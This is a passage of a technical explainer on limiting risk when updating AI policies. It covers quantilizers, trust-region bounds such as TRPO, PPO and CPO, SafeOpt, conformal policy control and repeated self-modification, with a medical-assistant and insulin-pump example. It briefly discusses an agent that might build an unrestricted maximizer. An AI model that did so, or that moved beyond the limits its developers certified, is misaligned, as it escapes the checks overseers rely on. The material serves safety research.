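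Developers can enforce such a cap without computing any probabilities. If the safe assistant drafts five answers to each question and a scoring program picks one, no answer becomes more than five times as likely as before. Training on selected answers has a similar effect. Russo analyses the common practice of collecting a model's outputs and training it to imitate the successful ones. By Bayes' rule, exact imitation multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of success divided by the average chance for that question. If at least 20% of the answers to every question count as successes, this ratio can't exceed 5. Real training approximates exact imitation, so the cap is only as reliable as that approximation.

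Most objections concern the base distribution. The bound is relative, so if the safe policy carries a small risk of disaster that 1,000 records didn't reveal, a quantilizer may make it five times larger. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on this distribution and works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A later post, *When to use quantilization*, argues that the method beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions do substantially better than typical ones. It also expresses doubt that the assumptions fit a fully general, autonomous task, where even demonstrated actions can have complicated later effects.

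Another objection is that an agent content with good results might build a maximizer to get them. Taylor replies that a quantilizer would be unlikely to do so, because building a maximizer would be a bizarre action under a sensible base distribution. This reply again depends on the base distribution, which must make the action so rare that it stays rare even after its probability is multiplied by 1/q.

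Repeated decisions are a more serious difficulty. If a quantilizer makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top 20%, a whole sequence can become 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, times as likely as under the base distribution. To limit that factor to 5 for the whole sequence, it would have to choose each action from the top 85%, which is barely any optimization. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences by treating the unknown cost as a penalty added to the reward at each step. This generalizes an assumption of independent costs in repeated games.

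### When early decisions change later situations

Reinforcement learning usually weights a reward or harm t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead.

Suppose that in every situation the new policy's choice is within a total variation of τ of the old one's. Two agents, one following each policy, can then run side by side and choose the same action with probability 1 − τ at each step. Once they differ, they may end up in different situations, so a worst-case bound has to treat everything from that point on as harmful. The discounted share of time from the first difference onwards is

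τ / (1 − γ(1 − τ)).

If average risk may rise by at most 4 percentage points and the discount is 0.99, τ can be at most about 0.0004. The new policy may then differ from the old one in about one decision in 2,400, compared with one in 25 for an isolated decision. If KL divergence is limited in every situation instead, the divergences add up over roughly 100 steps, so the limit from Pinsker's inequality falls from 0.0032 to 0.000032.

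Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, asked the related question of how far an agent can move and still be certain to improve. Their method, conservative policy iteration, follows a more ambitious target policy with a small probability m and the current policy otherwise. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the current policy's usual behaviour, counting later effects. Let A be the average advantage of the target's actions in the situations that the current policy visits, on a scale where earning the highest reward at every step counts as 1.

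1. If the agent kept visiting the same situations, the mixture would improve performance by m · A / (1 − γ).
2. Earlier departures from the current policy can lead to unfamiliar situations where the target's choices are bad. This costs at most 2m² / (1 − γ)², because it takes one departure to get there and another to choose badly.
3. The gain grows with m and the loss with m², so a small enough m always helps if A is positive. The difference is largest at m = (1 − γ) · A / 4, where the improvement is at least A²/8.

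At a discount of 0.99 and A = 0.1, the agent may follow the target in one decision out of 4,000, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. Even at the highest possible advantage, A = 1, it may do so in only one out of 400. Kakade and Langford note that their main inequality holds with equality in a two-state example, so no proof can tighten it without further assumptions.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any new policy:

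performance of π ≥ L(π) − C · (largest KL divergence in any situation), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)².

L(π) is the performance the new policy would have if it visited the same situations as the old one, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any situation. If the agent keeps its current policy, the right side equals its current performance. If the agent always switches to the policy that maximizes the right side, its performance therefore never gets worse.

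The penalty C is 360ε at a discount of 0.9 and 39,600ε at 0.99. At the 0.99 discount, with ε = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, total performance is at most 100. An update predicted to add 1 to that total is guaranteed to help only if the KL divergence stays below 0.000025 in every situation.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applies the same kind of analysis to safety limits. Its algorithm estimates the new policy's harm in the situations the old policy visited, requires that estimate to meet the limit, and also restricts the average KL divergence. The true harm can then exceed the limit by at most γε · √(2·KL) / (1 − γ)², where ε now refers to harm. At a discount of 0.99, average risks of 1% and 5% correspond to total harms of 1 and 5. If the estimate stays at 1 and ε is 1, the KL divergence must be below 0.00000008 to guarantee a true total below 5. With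 a KL limit of 0.01, a common setting, the bound allows an excess of 1,400. Total harm cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is vacuous, although the algorithm still runs normally.

### Safe policy iteration and safe policy gradients

The loss term in conservative policy iteration is large enough to cover a target policy that differs completely from the current one. Safe policy iteration, which Matteo Pirotta and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses the actual difference instead. If the target moves at most 10% of the action probability in any situation, following it in 1% of decisions moves at most 0.1%, so the agent can safely follow it more often. A later journal article, *Safe Policy Iteration*, explains that closeness matters because similar policies visit similar situations, so the old policy's value estimates are still informative about the new one.

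The guarantees assume that the agent can evaluate its current policy accurately. In any large problem, the agent must approximate the values, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that neither method had a version that kept its guarantee at every step under approximation. Approximation errors can make the policy worse even with unlimited data.

Pirotta, Matteo Papini and colleagues also derived step sizes for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises performance fastest. Let g be the length of the estimated gradient, e the largest possible error in it, and M a limit on how quickly the true gradient can change. A step of size s along the estimate improves performance by at least

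s · g · (g − e) − M · s² · g² / 2.

The best step size is s = (g − e) / (M · g), which guarantees a gain of (g − e)² / 2M. When the error is as large as the gradient, the safe step size is zero. Gradients shrink as a policy approaches its best performance, and halving e takes about four times as much data, so Papini and colleagues let the amount of data per update grow during training. For a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve, like the insulin pump, M is also inversely proportional to the variance, so a pump that varies its doses less must learn in smaller steps.

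### Why practical methods take larger steps

Schulman and colleagues wrote that with the theoretical penalty "the step sizes would be very small". Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces this penalty on the largest KL divergence in any situation with a fixed limit on the average divergence across situations. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds that no single penalty coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

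Both changes give up the guarantee. The average can be small even when behaviour changes completely in a rare situation: if the KL divergence is 1 in one situation out of 10,000 and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.0001. The substitution is still common. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) proves a bound that uses the largest divergence but trains on the average, because a separate constraint for every situation is impractical.

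TRPO computes KL divergence in the direction that averages the log ratio under the old policy, which mainly penalizes dropping old actions. In that direction, the dose-naming assistant's distance is 0.0095 instead of 0.036, so it would fall within a limit of 0.01.

Large steps often work because most tasks are unlike the worst case the bounds allow for, in which a single unusual action leads straight to the worst possible situations. TRPO's performance, for example, rose fairly steadily in simulated walking and Atari games. Researchers who train in a simulator can also measure each new policy with fresh data and discard a bad update with little harm. Neither reason does much to justify large steps when the agent's mistakes harm patients.

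Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, replaces the KL limit with a check on each sampled action. Once the action's likelihood ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. If every ratio stayed in that range, total variation would be at most 0.1 per decision, which is 240 times the limit of 0.0004. But updates for other actions can still move a ratio out of the range. *Mirror Learning* (2022) states that PPO fails to limit the size of updates in either KL divergence or likelihood ratio, but that it has trained policies successfully on many kinds of tasks.

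Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO restricts the wrong changes. Total variation is half the average of |w − 1|, but PPO checks |w − 1| on only one sampled token (a word or part of a word). When a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, as with the dose-naming assistant, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update. A fall from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO doesn't clip, although it moves 19 times as much probability. Replacing the ratio check with an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence made training faster and more stable. The elementary bounds support the objection in the second example, because moving 19% of the probability could add 19 percentage points of risk. In the first example, the choice of check depends on what the developers want to prevent. The total variation is less than one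 percentage point, so overall risk rises by less than that, but limiting total variation wouldn't stop a particular rare harm from becoming 100 times as common.

Developers usually train language models without a discount (γ = 1), which makes the penalty C infinite. Bounds for answers of a fixed length T avoid this, but the classical version grows with T². *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for a 4,096-token answer with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 if total variation is also known to be small, but both are still vacuous. The paper also proves that no bound on the average divergence can limit the largest one, and proposes leaving an answer out of training if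 the divergence at any token exceeds the limit.

These bounds certify improvement, which is harder than limiting harm. Under the same conditions, the KL divergences of the 4,096 tokens add up to at most 0.41, so Pinsker's inequality limits total variation over whole answers to 0.45. The risk can then rise by at most 45 percentage points, which is a poor guarantee but not a vacuous one. Keeping the rise to 4 points would require a KL divergence below 0.0000008 per token. Software differences alone can cause that much divergence. Li, Liu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both report that the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical parameters.

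### Replacing overlap with smoothness

All these rules require overlap between the old and new agents' actions, so they fail for an agent that doesn't randomize. If the old insulin pump always gives 10 units and the new one always gives 10.5, the likelihood ratio is infinite and total variation is 1. But if developers know how quickly risk can change with the dose, they can still bound the new risk.

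SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses this idea to search for good settings of a machine or treatment:

1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results so far, and compute an upper limit on the risk at each safe setting.
3. Add every setting for which the upper limit at some safe setting, plus K times the distance between the two, is within the tolerance. K is the fastest rate at which risk can change.
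4. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe region, test the most uncertain one. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the risk at the usual dose is at most 1.7% and K is 2 percentage points per unit. With a tolerance of 5%, the pump may raise the dose by up to 1.65 units. If tests at the new dose show a risk of at most 2%, it may raise the dose by up to another 1.5 units. The search can eventually move far from the usual dose because each step relies on new data from nearby, but it can't cross an unsafe range to reach safe doses beyond it. If K is really 4, the risk after the first step could be as high as 8.3%. Some versions of SafeOpt drop K and use the statistical model's confidence limits instead, but these depend on a similar assumption about how smooth the risk is.

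Robust conformal planning applies smoothness to an agent whose surroundings react to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around that path. Recorded walks show how large the margin must be to contain the real path 90% of the time. But if the car drives closer or faster, the pedestrian walks differently, and the records no longer apply. Reweighting can't correct this, because nobody knows the probabilities of the pedestrian's reactions.

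They assume instead that a small change in the car's plan causes a limited change in the pedestrian's path. The new margin must then satisfy

new margin ≥ q + K · (change in the plan),

where q is the margin that the latest data support and K is the largest shift in the pedestrian's path per unit of change in the plan. The rule is circular, because the plan depends on the margin. The planner can search for the smallest margin that works, or use a formula if a one-metre change in the margin changes the plan by a limited amount. Multiplying that amount by K gives κ, the shift in the pedestrian's path, in metres, for each metre of change in the margin. When the data support a smaller margin than the current one, r, the new margin is

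(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

With a current margin of 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the new margin is 1.33 metres. This is q plus the 0.33 metres that the pedestrian may shift when the margin shrinks by 0.67 metres. If the margin must instead grow, the formula is (q − κr) / (1 − κ). For q = 2.2 metres, it gives 2.4 metres at κ = 0.5 but 4 metres at κ = 0.9. It has no solution once κ reaches 1, because each increase in the margin could cause an equal or larger shift in the pedestrian's path. The proof that the margin settles over many rounds requires κ below 1/3.

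Unlike with likelihood ratios, the number of records needed doesn't grow with the size of the change. For a 5% tolerance and a 5% failure probability, about 600 walks are enough for any new plan. A larger change instead requires a larger margin, until the car can't find a plan that respects it. The car then has to keep its old plan or stop, so the limit to its progress is at least visible.

A value of K that is too low gives no such warning. Suppose that all recorded pedestrians strayed between 0.9 and 1 metre from their predicted paths, and the developers add 0.2 metres for a new plan. If the plan actually shifts everyone by 0.5 metres, every pedestrian strays at least 1.4 metres, so the 1.2-metre margin contains none of their paths and coverage is zero instead of the promised 90%. An error in likelihood ratios can reduce coverage by at most half the error's average size, but a small error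 in K has no comparable limit if the recorded distances are close together. Leaving the term out altogether, the extreme case, reduced coverage to near zero in the early rounds of a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

The guarantee requires a K that holds for all plans, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow users to substitute an estimate from data. Such an estimate tends to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Without measurement noise it can't be too high, because the steepest response among the plans tried can't exceed the steepest possible response. A cautious K also has a drawback, particularly over long plans, because small differences can compound. If a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 5% per step, it can become 11 times larger in 50 steps. Recalibrating after each round reveals when K is too low, but only after the car has driven a full round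 among pedestrians with too small a margin.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to controllers that rely on an imperfect model of a machine. In its example, ignoring the shift causes a failure even though every calibration run was safe. The machine must keep a quantity x at or above zero. In the model, a positive input raises x, but on the real machine it lowers x. The calibration policy always applies a negative input, so x rises and the runs are safe. The developers measure the model's error in these runs and build a new controller with that error as its margin. When x is zero, the new controller has to apply a positive input at least as large as the margin. This pushes x below zero, and a larger margin would push it down faster.

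## A step-size rule calibrated on data from the safe policy

The worst-case rules use only the old policy's average harm. The developers of the medical assistant also have 1,000 records that show which answers did the harm. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Prinster and colleagues presented conformal policy control, a way to set the ratio cap β from such records. If the new policy mostly avoids the harmful answers, the cap can be high or even unnecessary.

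### Blending the safe and optimized policies

The capped policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of two numbers:

π_β(a|x) = min( π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ) / ψ(β).

Here ψ(β) is the sum of those smaller numbers over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a new "advice-first" assistant gives direct advice 80% of the time and refers the patient 20% of the time, while the safe assistant advises 10% of the time and refers 90%. The likelihood ratios are 8 for advice and 0.22 for a referral. When β is 0.22 or less, the cap applies to both kinds of answer, and dividing by ψ gives back the safe policy. When β is 8 or more, the cap applies to neither, which leaves the new policy unchanged. As β rises from 0.22 to 8, the result shifts gradually from the safe policy to the new one.

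After the division, an answer's weight can be as high as β/ψ(β), which is usually more than β. At β = 1, the two smaller numbers are 0.1 for advice and 0.2 for a referral. Dividing each by their sum, 0.3, means the capped assistant advises a third of the time, 3.3 times as often as the safe one.

The capped policy gives zero probability, at every β, to any answer the safe policy never gives, so it stays within the range of answers the records can cover. But if the new policy never gives some answer that the safe one does, no positive β exactly recovers the safe policy. Prinster and colleagues suggest fixing this by mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one. With a 1% share, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's can't fall below 0.01, so β = 0.01 gives the safe policy.

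### One pass through the search

The developers then look for the largest β that the records support:

1. They have the new assistant draft answers that nobody receives, and use the ratios of these drafts and of the recorded answers to make a rising list of candidate values for β.
2. Starting with the smallest β, they compute each recorded answer's weight under the capped policy.
3. They add one imaginary answer, which has the largest possible weight and causes the maximum loss of 1. It stands for the next answer, whose harm nobody knows yet.
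4. They compute the weighted average loss of all 1,001 answers.
5. If it is within the tolerance, they move to the next β. At the first failure they stop and keep the previous value.

Suppose that all 10 harmful records are among the 100 instances of direct advice, and that the tolerance is 5%. At β = 1.5, the smaller numbers are 0.15 for advice and 0.2 for a referral, so ψ is 0.35 and advice has a weight of 4.29. The harmful records contribute 42.9 and the imaginary answer another 4.29. Their total, 47.2, is 4.7% of the sum of all the weights, 1,004.3, so β = 1.5 passes.

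| β | Share of direct advice | Largest weight | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 | 3.7% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| 1.68 | 46% | 4.6 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.5% |

With finely spaced candidates, the search stops at 1.68, and the assistant may give direct advice 46% of the time. This is slightly less than the 50% that the worst-case ratio cap allows if the old risk is exactly 1%. But if all 10 harmful answers had been referrals, the estimate at β = 8 would be only 1.0%, and the developers could release the new assistant unchanged, whereas the worst-case cap would still be 50%.

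The developers can repeat the search for another tolerance without retraining anything. The same records allow direct advice 18% of the time at a tolerance of 2%, and the full 80% at a tolerance of 10%.

As with other conformal methods, the guarantee is marginal. The exact binomial limit on the old risk is 1.7%, and multiplying it by the final weight of 4.6 gives almost 8%. The 46% policy would therefore fail a high-confidence test based on this limit.

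### Why the search starts at the safe end

Risk doesn't always rise with β. Suppose the assistant can also ask the patient a harmless follow-up question, and 10 of 100 recorded pieces of direct advice were harmful.

| | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 86% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Direct advice | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Follow-up question | 4% | 60% | 15 |

The share of advice grows to 58% as β rises to 3, then falls back to 30% as β rises further and follow-up questions replace some of the advice. The estimated risk stays within a 5% tolerance up to β = 1.27, exceeds it from there to 9.5, and is within it again from 9.5 to 15.

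Standard conformal risk control searches from the most aggressive setting towards the safest and stops at the first one that passes, so it would accept the new policy in full. The upward search stops at β = 1.27. That caution is unnecessary here, because the new policy's true risk is about 3% if the recorded rate of harmful advice is accurate. In general, though, a pass at a high β is more likely to be luck, because the effective sample size is smaller, at about 100 for β = 15 compared with about 380 for β = 1.

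The upward search also protects against the earlier failure in which one of 250,000 bad settings passed by chance. With 20 records and a true risk of 50% at every setting except the safest, the search would almost certainly stop at the first bad setting.

### Extending conformal risk control

Prinster and colleagues first prove a result, which they call generalized conformal risk control, for ordinary settings such as the strictness of a filter. Their example is a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a medical answer, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Suppose an answer has one false claim with a confidence score of 0.9 and two true claims with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. Without a filter, a third of the claims are false. Deleting claims that score below 0.6 raises the share to half, and deleting those below 0.8 leaves only the false claim. The loss drops to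 zero once the filter deletes everything.

The rule chooses the least cautious setting such that it and every safer setting pass. This is equivalent to the repair that Angelopoulos and colleagues had proposed for average losses, though their guarantee held only for unlimited data.

The search order alone doesn't give a finite-sample guarantee. The paper proves this with a small counterexample, shown here for a tolerance of two thirds. Two of three answers are on record, and each of the three is equally likely to be the unseen one.

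| Setting | Loss of answer 1 | Loss of answer 2 | Loss of answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bold | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A setting passes if the two recorded losses plus the assumed loss of 1 add up to at most 2. If answer 1 is unseen, every setting passes and the developers choose the boldest. If answer 2 is unseen, the boldest setting fails and they choose "bold". If answer 3 is unseen, they choose "cautious". In each case, the unseen answer has a loss of 1 under the chosen setting, so the risk is 100% instead of 67%.

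This happens because a single record can change the chosen setting. The theorem therefore includes a replace-one stability term, ε, the average change in the chosen setting when one calibration record replaces another. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of the setting, the risk is at most α + Kε. If the developers know K, they can lower their target enough to bring the guarantee back down to α.

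The filter example doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions. The share of false claims jumps from a third to a half as soon as the threshold passes 0.5, so no finite K describes it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* mentions that randomizing the setting slightly could fix this by making the expected loss change smoothly.

### The guarantee for policies

Because β acts on the policy and not on the loss, the smoothness condition applies to something the developers can compute. Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy always meets it: if β changes by some factor, no answer's probability changes by more than that factor. For losses between 0 and 1, the main theorem is

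average risk ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε is now the average relative change in the chosen β when one record replaces another.

As in ordinary conformal risk control, the proof compares the developers' choice with that of someone who also knows the next answer's loss:

1. For that person's β, and for any smaller value fixed in the same way, the weighted average of all 1,001 losses is the true risk, and it is at most α.
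2. The developers assume the worst weight and loss for the unseen answer, so their β is never larger.
3. But their β isn't fixed in the same way, since it depends on which answer is unseen. Smoothness limits how much this can matter, and that limit is the extra term.

The advice-first assistant shows how large the term can be. Suppose it has given 1,001 answers, of which 10 are harmful advice, 90 are harmless advice and 901 are harmless referrals, and each answer in turn is treated as the unseen one. The search stops near β = 1.68 when the unseen answer is harmless, but continues to 2.0 when it is harmful, because only nine harmful answers then remain on record. The cap is therefore loosest when the next answer is harmful. By a rough calculation, ε is between 1% and 2%, so the theorem guarantees a risk of at most about 6% or 7%.

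The exact risk in this case, averaged over which answer is unseen, is 4.99%. The imaginary harmful answer already makes up for the instability, so the extra term is pessimistic. The exact risk can be calculated only in a toy example where every probability is known. The published algorithm compares its estimate with α and does not account for ε, so developers who need a strict 5% guarantee would have to estimate ε and choose a lower target.

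### Producing answers from the capped policy

A language model can give too many different answers to list all their capped probabilities, but accept–reject sampling works without the list. The new assistant drafts an answer, and a program computes its ratio r and accepts it with probability min(1, β/r). If the program rejects the draft, the assistant writes another. At β = 1.68, the program accepts every referral and 21% of the advice, so advice makes up the intended 46% of accepted answers. Patients never see the rejected drafts, but producing them adds computing time and delay.

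Drafting from the new policy takes 1/ψ(β) attempts per answer on average, or 2.7 here. The developers can also draft from the safe policy and accept with probability min(1, r/β), which takes β/ψ(β) attempts, or 4.6. Drafting from the safe policy therefore takes fewer attempts than drafting from the new policy when β is below 1, and more when β is above 1.

The average number of drafts needed from the safe policy for each answer equals the largest weight. With 1,000 records and a 5% tolerance, the imaginary answer uses up the whole tolerance when that weight reaches 52.6, the ceiling derived earlier for conformal intervals. In a first round, the developers therefore need at most about 53 drafts per answer on average. A million records would raise this limit to about 53,000, so a policy that passes calibration could still need too many drafts to be practical.

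Prinster and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to draft from a mixture of the safe and new policies, which can reduce rejections. For the advice-first assistant, choosing the safe policy for 49% of answers and the new one for 51% reproduces the capped policy with no rejections, but only because there are just two kinds of answer. The other is independence Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which compares each draft with the last accepted one and needs no global limit on the ratio. Its answers follow the capped policy only after enough steps, so the theorem doesn't cover a sampler that stops too early.

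Accept–reject sampling lets developers use part of a policy that would be unsafe as a whole, whereas Seldonian algorithms can only certify a policy or return no solution.

### How far harmless records extend the range

In the most favourable case for the insulin pump, none of the 1,000 recorded doses did any harm. If the new policy raises the average dose by three standard deviations, the search then stops at a β of about 24, and the capped policy raises the average by 2.2 standard deviations. If the new policy raises it by five, β is about 0.42 and the capped policy raises the average by 2.4. The increase is only slightly larger because a policy with a largest weight of 52.6 can raise the average by at most 2.44 standard deviations, which it does by choosing only from the top 1.9% of the safe policy's doses, as a quantilizer would.

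That top 1.9% contains about 19 of the 1,000 records. Nineteen harmless records and one imaginary harmful one have an average harm rate of exactly 5%, so the policy passes. But at 95% confidence, 19 harmless records are compatible with a true risk of up to 15%.

When evidence is limited, the rule returns a policy closer to the safe one instead of reporting a vacuous bound. With only 18 records, too few for a finite 95% interval, the pump keeps its old policy. The medical assistant also keeps its old policy if the tolerance is 1%, because its estimated risk starts at 1.1%.

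After such a fallback, safety depends entirely on the assumption that the old policy's risk is within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues accept any existing policy that meets this condition. When developers know little about the old policy, they suggest a looser tolerance, which gives a weaker guarantee. If the old policy gave 10 harmful answers in 1,000 but its true risk is 1.5%, a developer who declares a tolerance of 1% has no guarantee, even when using the old policy unchanged.

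### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture. If half the records come from an assistant that gives advice 10% of the time and half from one that gives it 40% of the time, the mixture gives advice 25% of the time. If a new policy gives advice 50% of the time, advice gets a weight of 50% / 25% = 2. The proof doesn't cover this approximation, which treats the records as independent draws from the mixture and ignores that the second assistant learned from the first one's records.

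The largest weight is also estimated from sampled drafts. The ceiling depends on this estimate, so if the estimate is too low, the developers won't see that they no longer have enough evidence. Suppose they sample 100 answers from the dose-naming assistant. There is a 37% chance that none of them names a dose. If the records contain no dose either, every weight they see is about 0.99, and the estimated risk of the uncapped assistant is 1.1%. With the true largest weight of 100, the estimated risk would be about 10%.

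In a first round, the cap keeps this error from doing damage. If the list of candidates ends at the largest ratio the developers have seen, β can't exceed 0.99, and the capped assistant names doses as rarely as the old one. If a dose appears among the drafts, the search can continue until a dose's weight reaches about 42, which allows doses in 0.42% of answers. Developers could also skip the estimate and use β/ψ(β), because no first-round weight can exceed it.

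Later rounds lack this protection because the weight then compares the capped policy with the mixture, and the sample can miss an answer that the mixture rarely gives. If a fifth of the records came from the safe policy, five times β/ψ(β) is still a valid limit on the weight, but using it may leave the agent hardly able to move.

Another difficulty is that the published pseudocode estimates a single normalizer ψ for all situations, while repeated drafting for each patient gives every question its own ψ. Suppose β is 1 and the two assistants behave identically on half the questions, where ψ is 1, but differ enough on the other half that ψ is 0.2. A single normalizer gives the second half a sixth of the total weight instead of half, so any harm confined to those questions appears to be a third of its true size. The developers can correct this by sampling several drafts for each recorded question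 and estimating ψ separately for each.

Finally, β limits only how much the answers change, so the method still depends on patients asking the same kinds of question as before.

### Other ways to handle losses that aren't monotone

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, which Angelopoulos wrote at the same time, also bases its guarantee on stability, but for settings that change the loss. It compares the algorithm that developers run on n records with a reference algorithm run on those records plus the next case. If the reference algorithm keeps the risk at α minus some amount, and leaving out one record raises the average loss by no more than that amount, the developers' algorithm keeps the risk at α. The result applies to any number of settings at once.

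The size of the stability term depends on what the developers know about the loss:

- If they know only that it lies between 0 and 1 and that one setting is harmless, the excess risk shrinks roughly like 1/√n. For 101 possible settings, the paper's formula gives 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 records and 2.5 with 10,000. A 5% tolerance is therefore out of reach with 1,000 records.
- If the loss is smooth and its average crosses α steeply at one place, the excess shrinks like 1/n. For a loss that changes five times as fast as the average does at the crossing, it is about 0.5 points with 1,000 records.

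The paper estimates the term by resampling the records. The estimate was 0.006 for an image classifier that can decline to answer and 0.00007 for a tumour-marking model. Both are small enough to ignore, but no one has yet proved that the resampled estimates are reliable.

This algorithm picks the most aggressive setting that passes, even if safer ones fail, so it is never more cautious than the upward search. It also assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution; weighted data is left for future work. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* takes a third approach, using a margin that covers every setting on a grid and requires no stability, but is usually larger.

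### Conformal policy learning

The method in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) keeps the probability of treating someone who would have done better without treatment at or below α. In the paper's example, a treatment benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so treating everyone improves the average outcome despite the harm to the 40%. Conformal policy control doesn't compare a patient's outcome with what would have happened otherwise, because its loss measures only what happened after the answer the patient received.

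The method requires a yes-or-no treatment and a good-or-bad outcome. Suppose 500 people in a randomized trial received a drug, and a model ranks everyone by how safe the drug seems for them. For a new patient, the doctors count the treated people who had a bad outcome even though the model ranked them at least as safe as the new patient. They call this count k, compute p = (k + 1)/501, and give the drug only if p is at most 5%, so k can be at most 24. The ranking can come from any model trained on separate data. If the ranking is poor, fewer of the people the drug is safe for will get it, but the guarantee still holds.

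This count is too high, because some of those people would have had a bad outcome anyway. We can't tell which ones, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. The control group provides another upper bound, because the drug can harm only people who would have done well without it. Jin and Egami use whichever group gives the smaller upper bound for each type of patient. If 60% of a type do well with the drug and 10% do well without it, the harm rate is at most 40% based on the treated group and at most 10% based on the control group, so they calibrate with the control group. With accurate outcome models and enough data, this method gives the best average outcome that any rule can achieve while guaranteeing the harm limit.

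The guarantee holds at any sample size in a randomized experiment with known treatment probabilities. For records of ordinary medical practice, it holds only as the sample grows large, and only if either the model of doctors' choices or the model of outcomes is accurate. The limit applies to the share of all new patients who are harmed, treated or not, so a rule that treats 10% of patients can harm half of those it treats and still meet a 5% limit.

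Such a trial doesn't need a ratio cap, because the experimenters have already tried both options on similar people. Developers of a free-text assistant can't randomize over every possible answer, so they still have to limit how far it moves from the recorded answers.

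## Theory on many rounds of self-modification

When an agent improves itself repeatedly, limits that are safe for one step multiply. Suppose each version of the medical assistant may make any answer at most twice as likely as the previous version did. After six rounds, an answer can be 2⁶, or 64, times as likely as under the first policy. With 1,000 original records and a 5% tolerance, the conformal ceiling is 52.6, so those records can't support a finite interval for such an answer. The high-confidence threshold bounds are vacuous once the largest weight exceeds 3.7, which can happen in the second round. The simple risk bound rises from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%, so it exceeds the tolerance in the third round.

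Only an answer that becomes more likely in every round reaches these ratios. Direct advice starts at a probability of 10%, so it can't double four times without passing 100%, but a specific drug dose that starts at 0.01% can rise 64-fold to 0.64%. Compounding is therefore most extreme for rare behaviour, which the original records cover least.

### Anchoring, recalibrating or pooling

One response is to compare every version with the first policy. A total ratio cap of 5 spread evenly over six rounds allows a factor of 1.31 per round. The guarantee doesn't weaken with more rounds, because the worst-case bound covers every policy within the cap at once, but the agent can't move beyond a fixed distance from that first policy.

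The developers can instead release each new version, have clinicians check 1,000 of its answers, and treat it as the new safe policy. The largest weight then returns to 2 in every round. How far the agent may go next depends on the risk measured in the new records. If the new version's risk is still 1%, the worst-case ratio cap is again 5. If the risk has risen to 4%, the cap is 1.25, and at 5% the agent can't move at all.

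The third option is to pool the records from all rounds. If an answer's probability doubles every round, the first six policies give it 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times its original probability, or 10.5 times on average. The seventh policy gives it 64 times its original probability, so its weight relative to the pool is 64/10.5, or about 6.1.

| After six doublings | Records in use | Weight of the answer | Conformal ceiling at 5% |
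|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored to the first policy | 1,000 | 64 | 52.6 |
| Recalibrated on the latest policy | 1,000 | 2 | 52.6 |
| Pooled | 6,000 | 6.1 | 316 |

Pooling makes the best use of the labels, but the pooled records depend on one another, and the exact conformal weights that account for this dependence soon become infeasible to compute.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) avoids the problem by using old and new data for different purposes. The method trains a controller that decides which AI agents to call during a task. It fits candidate policies partly on data from earlier rounds, reweighted to the current policy, but uses only fresh data from the current policy to decide whether to adopt one. Training stops when no candidate has a positive lower bound on its gain.

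### Spending a failure probability over many rounds

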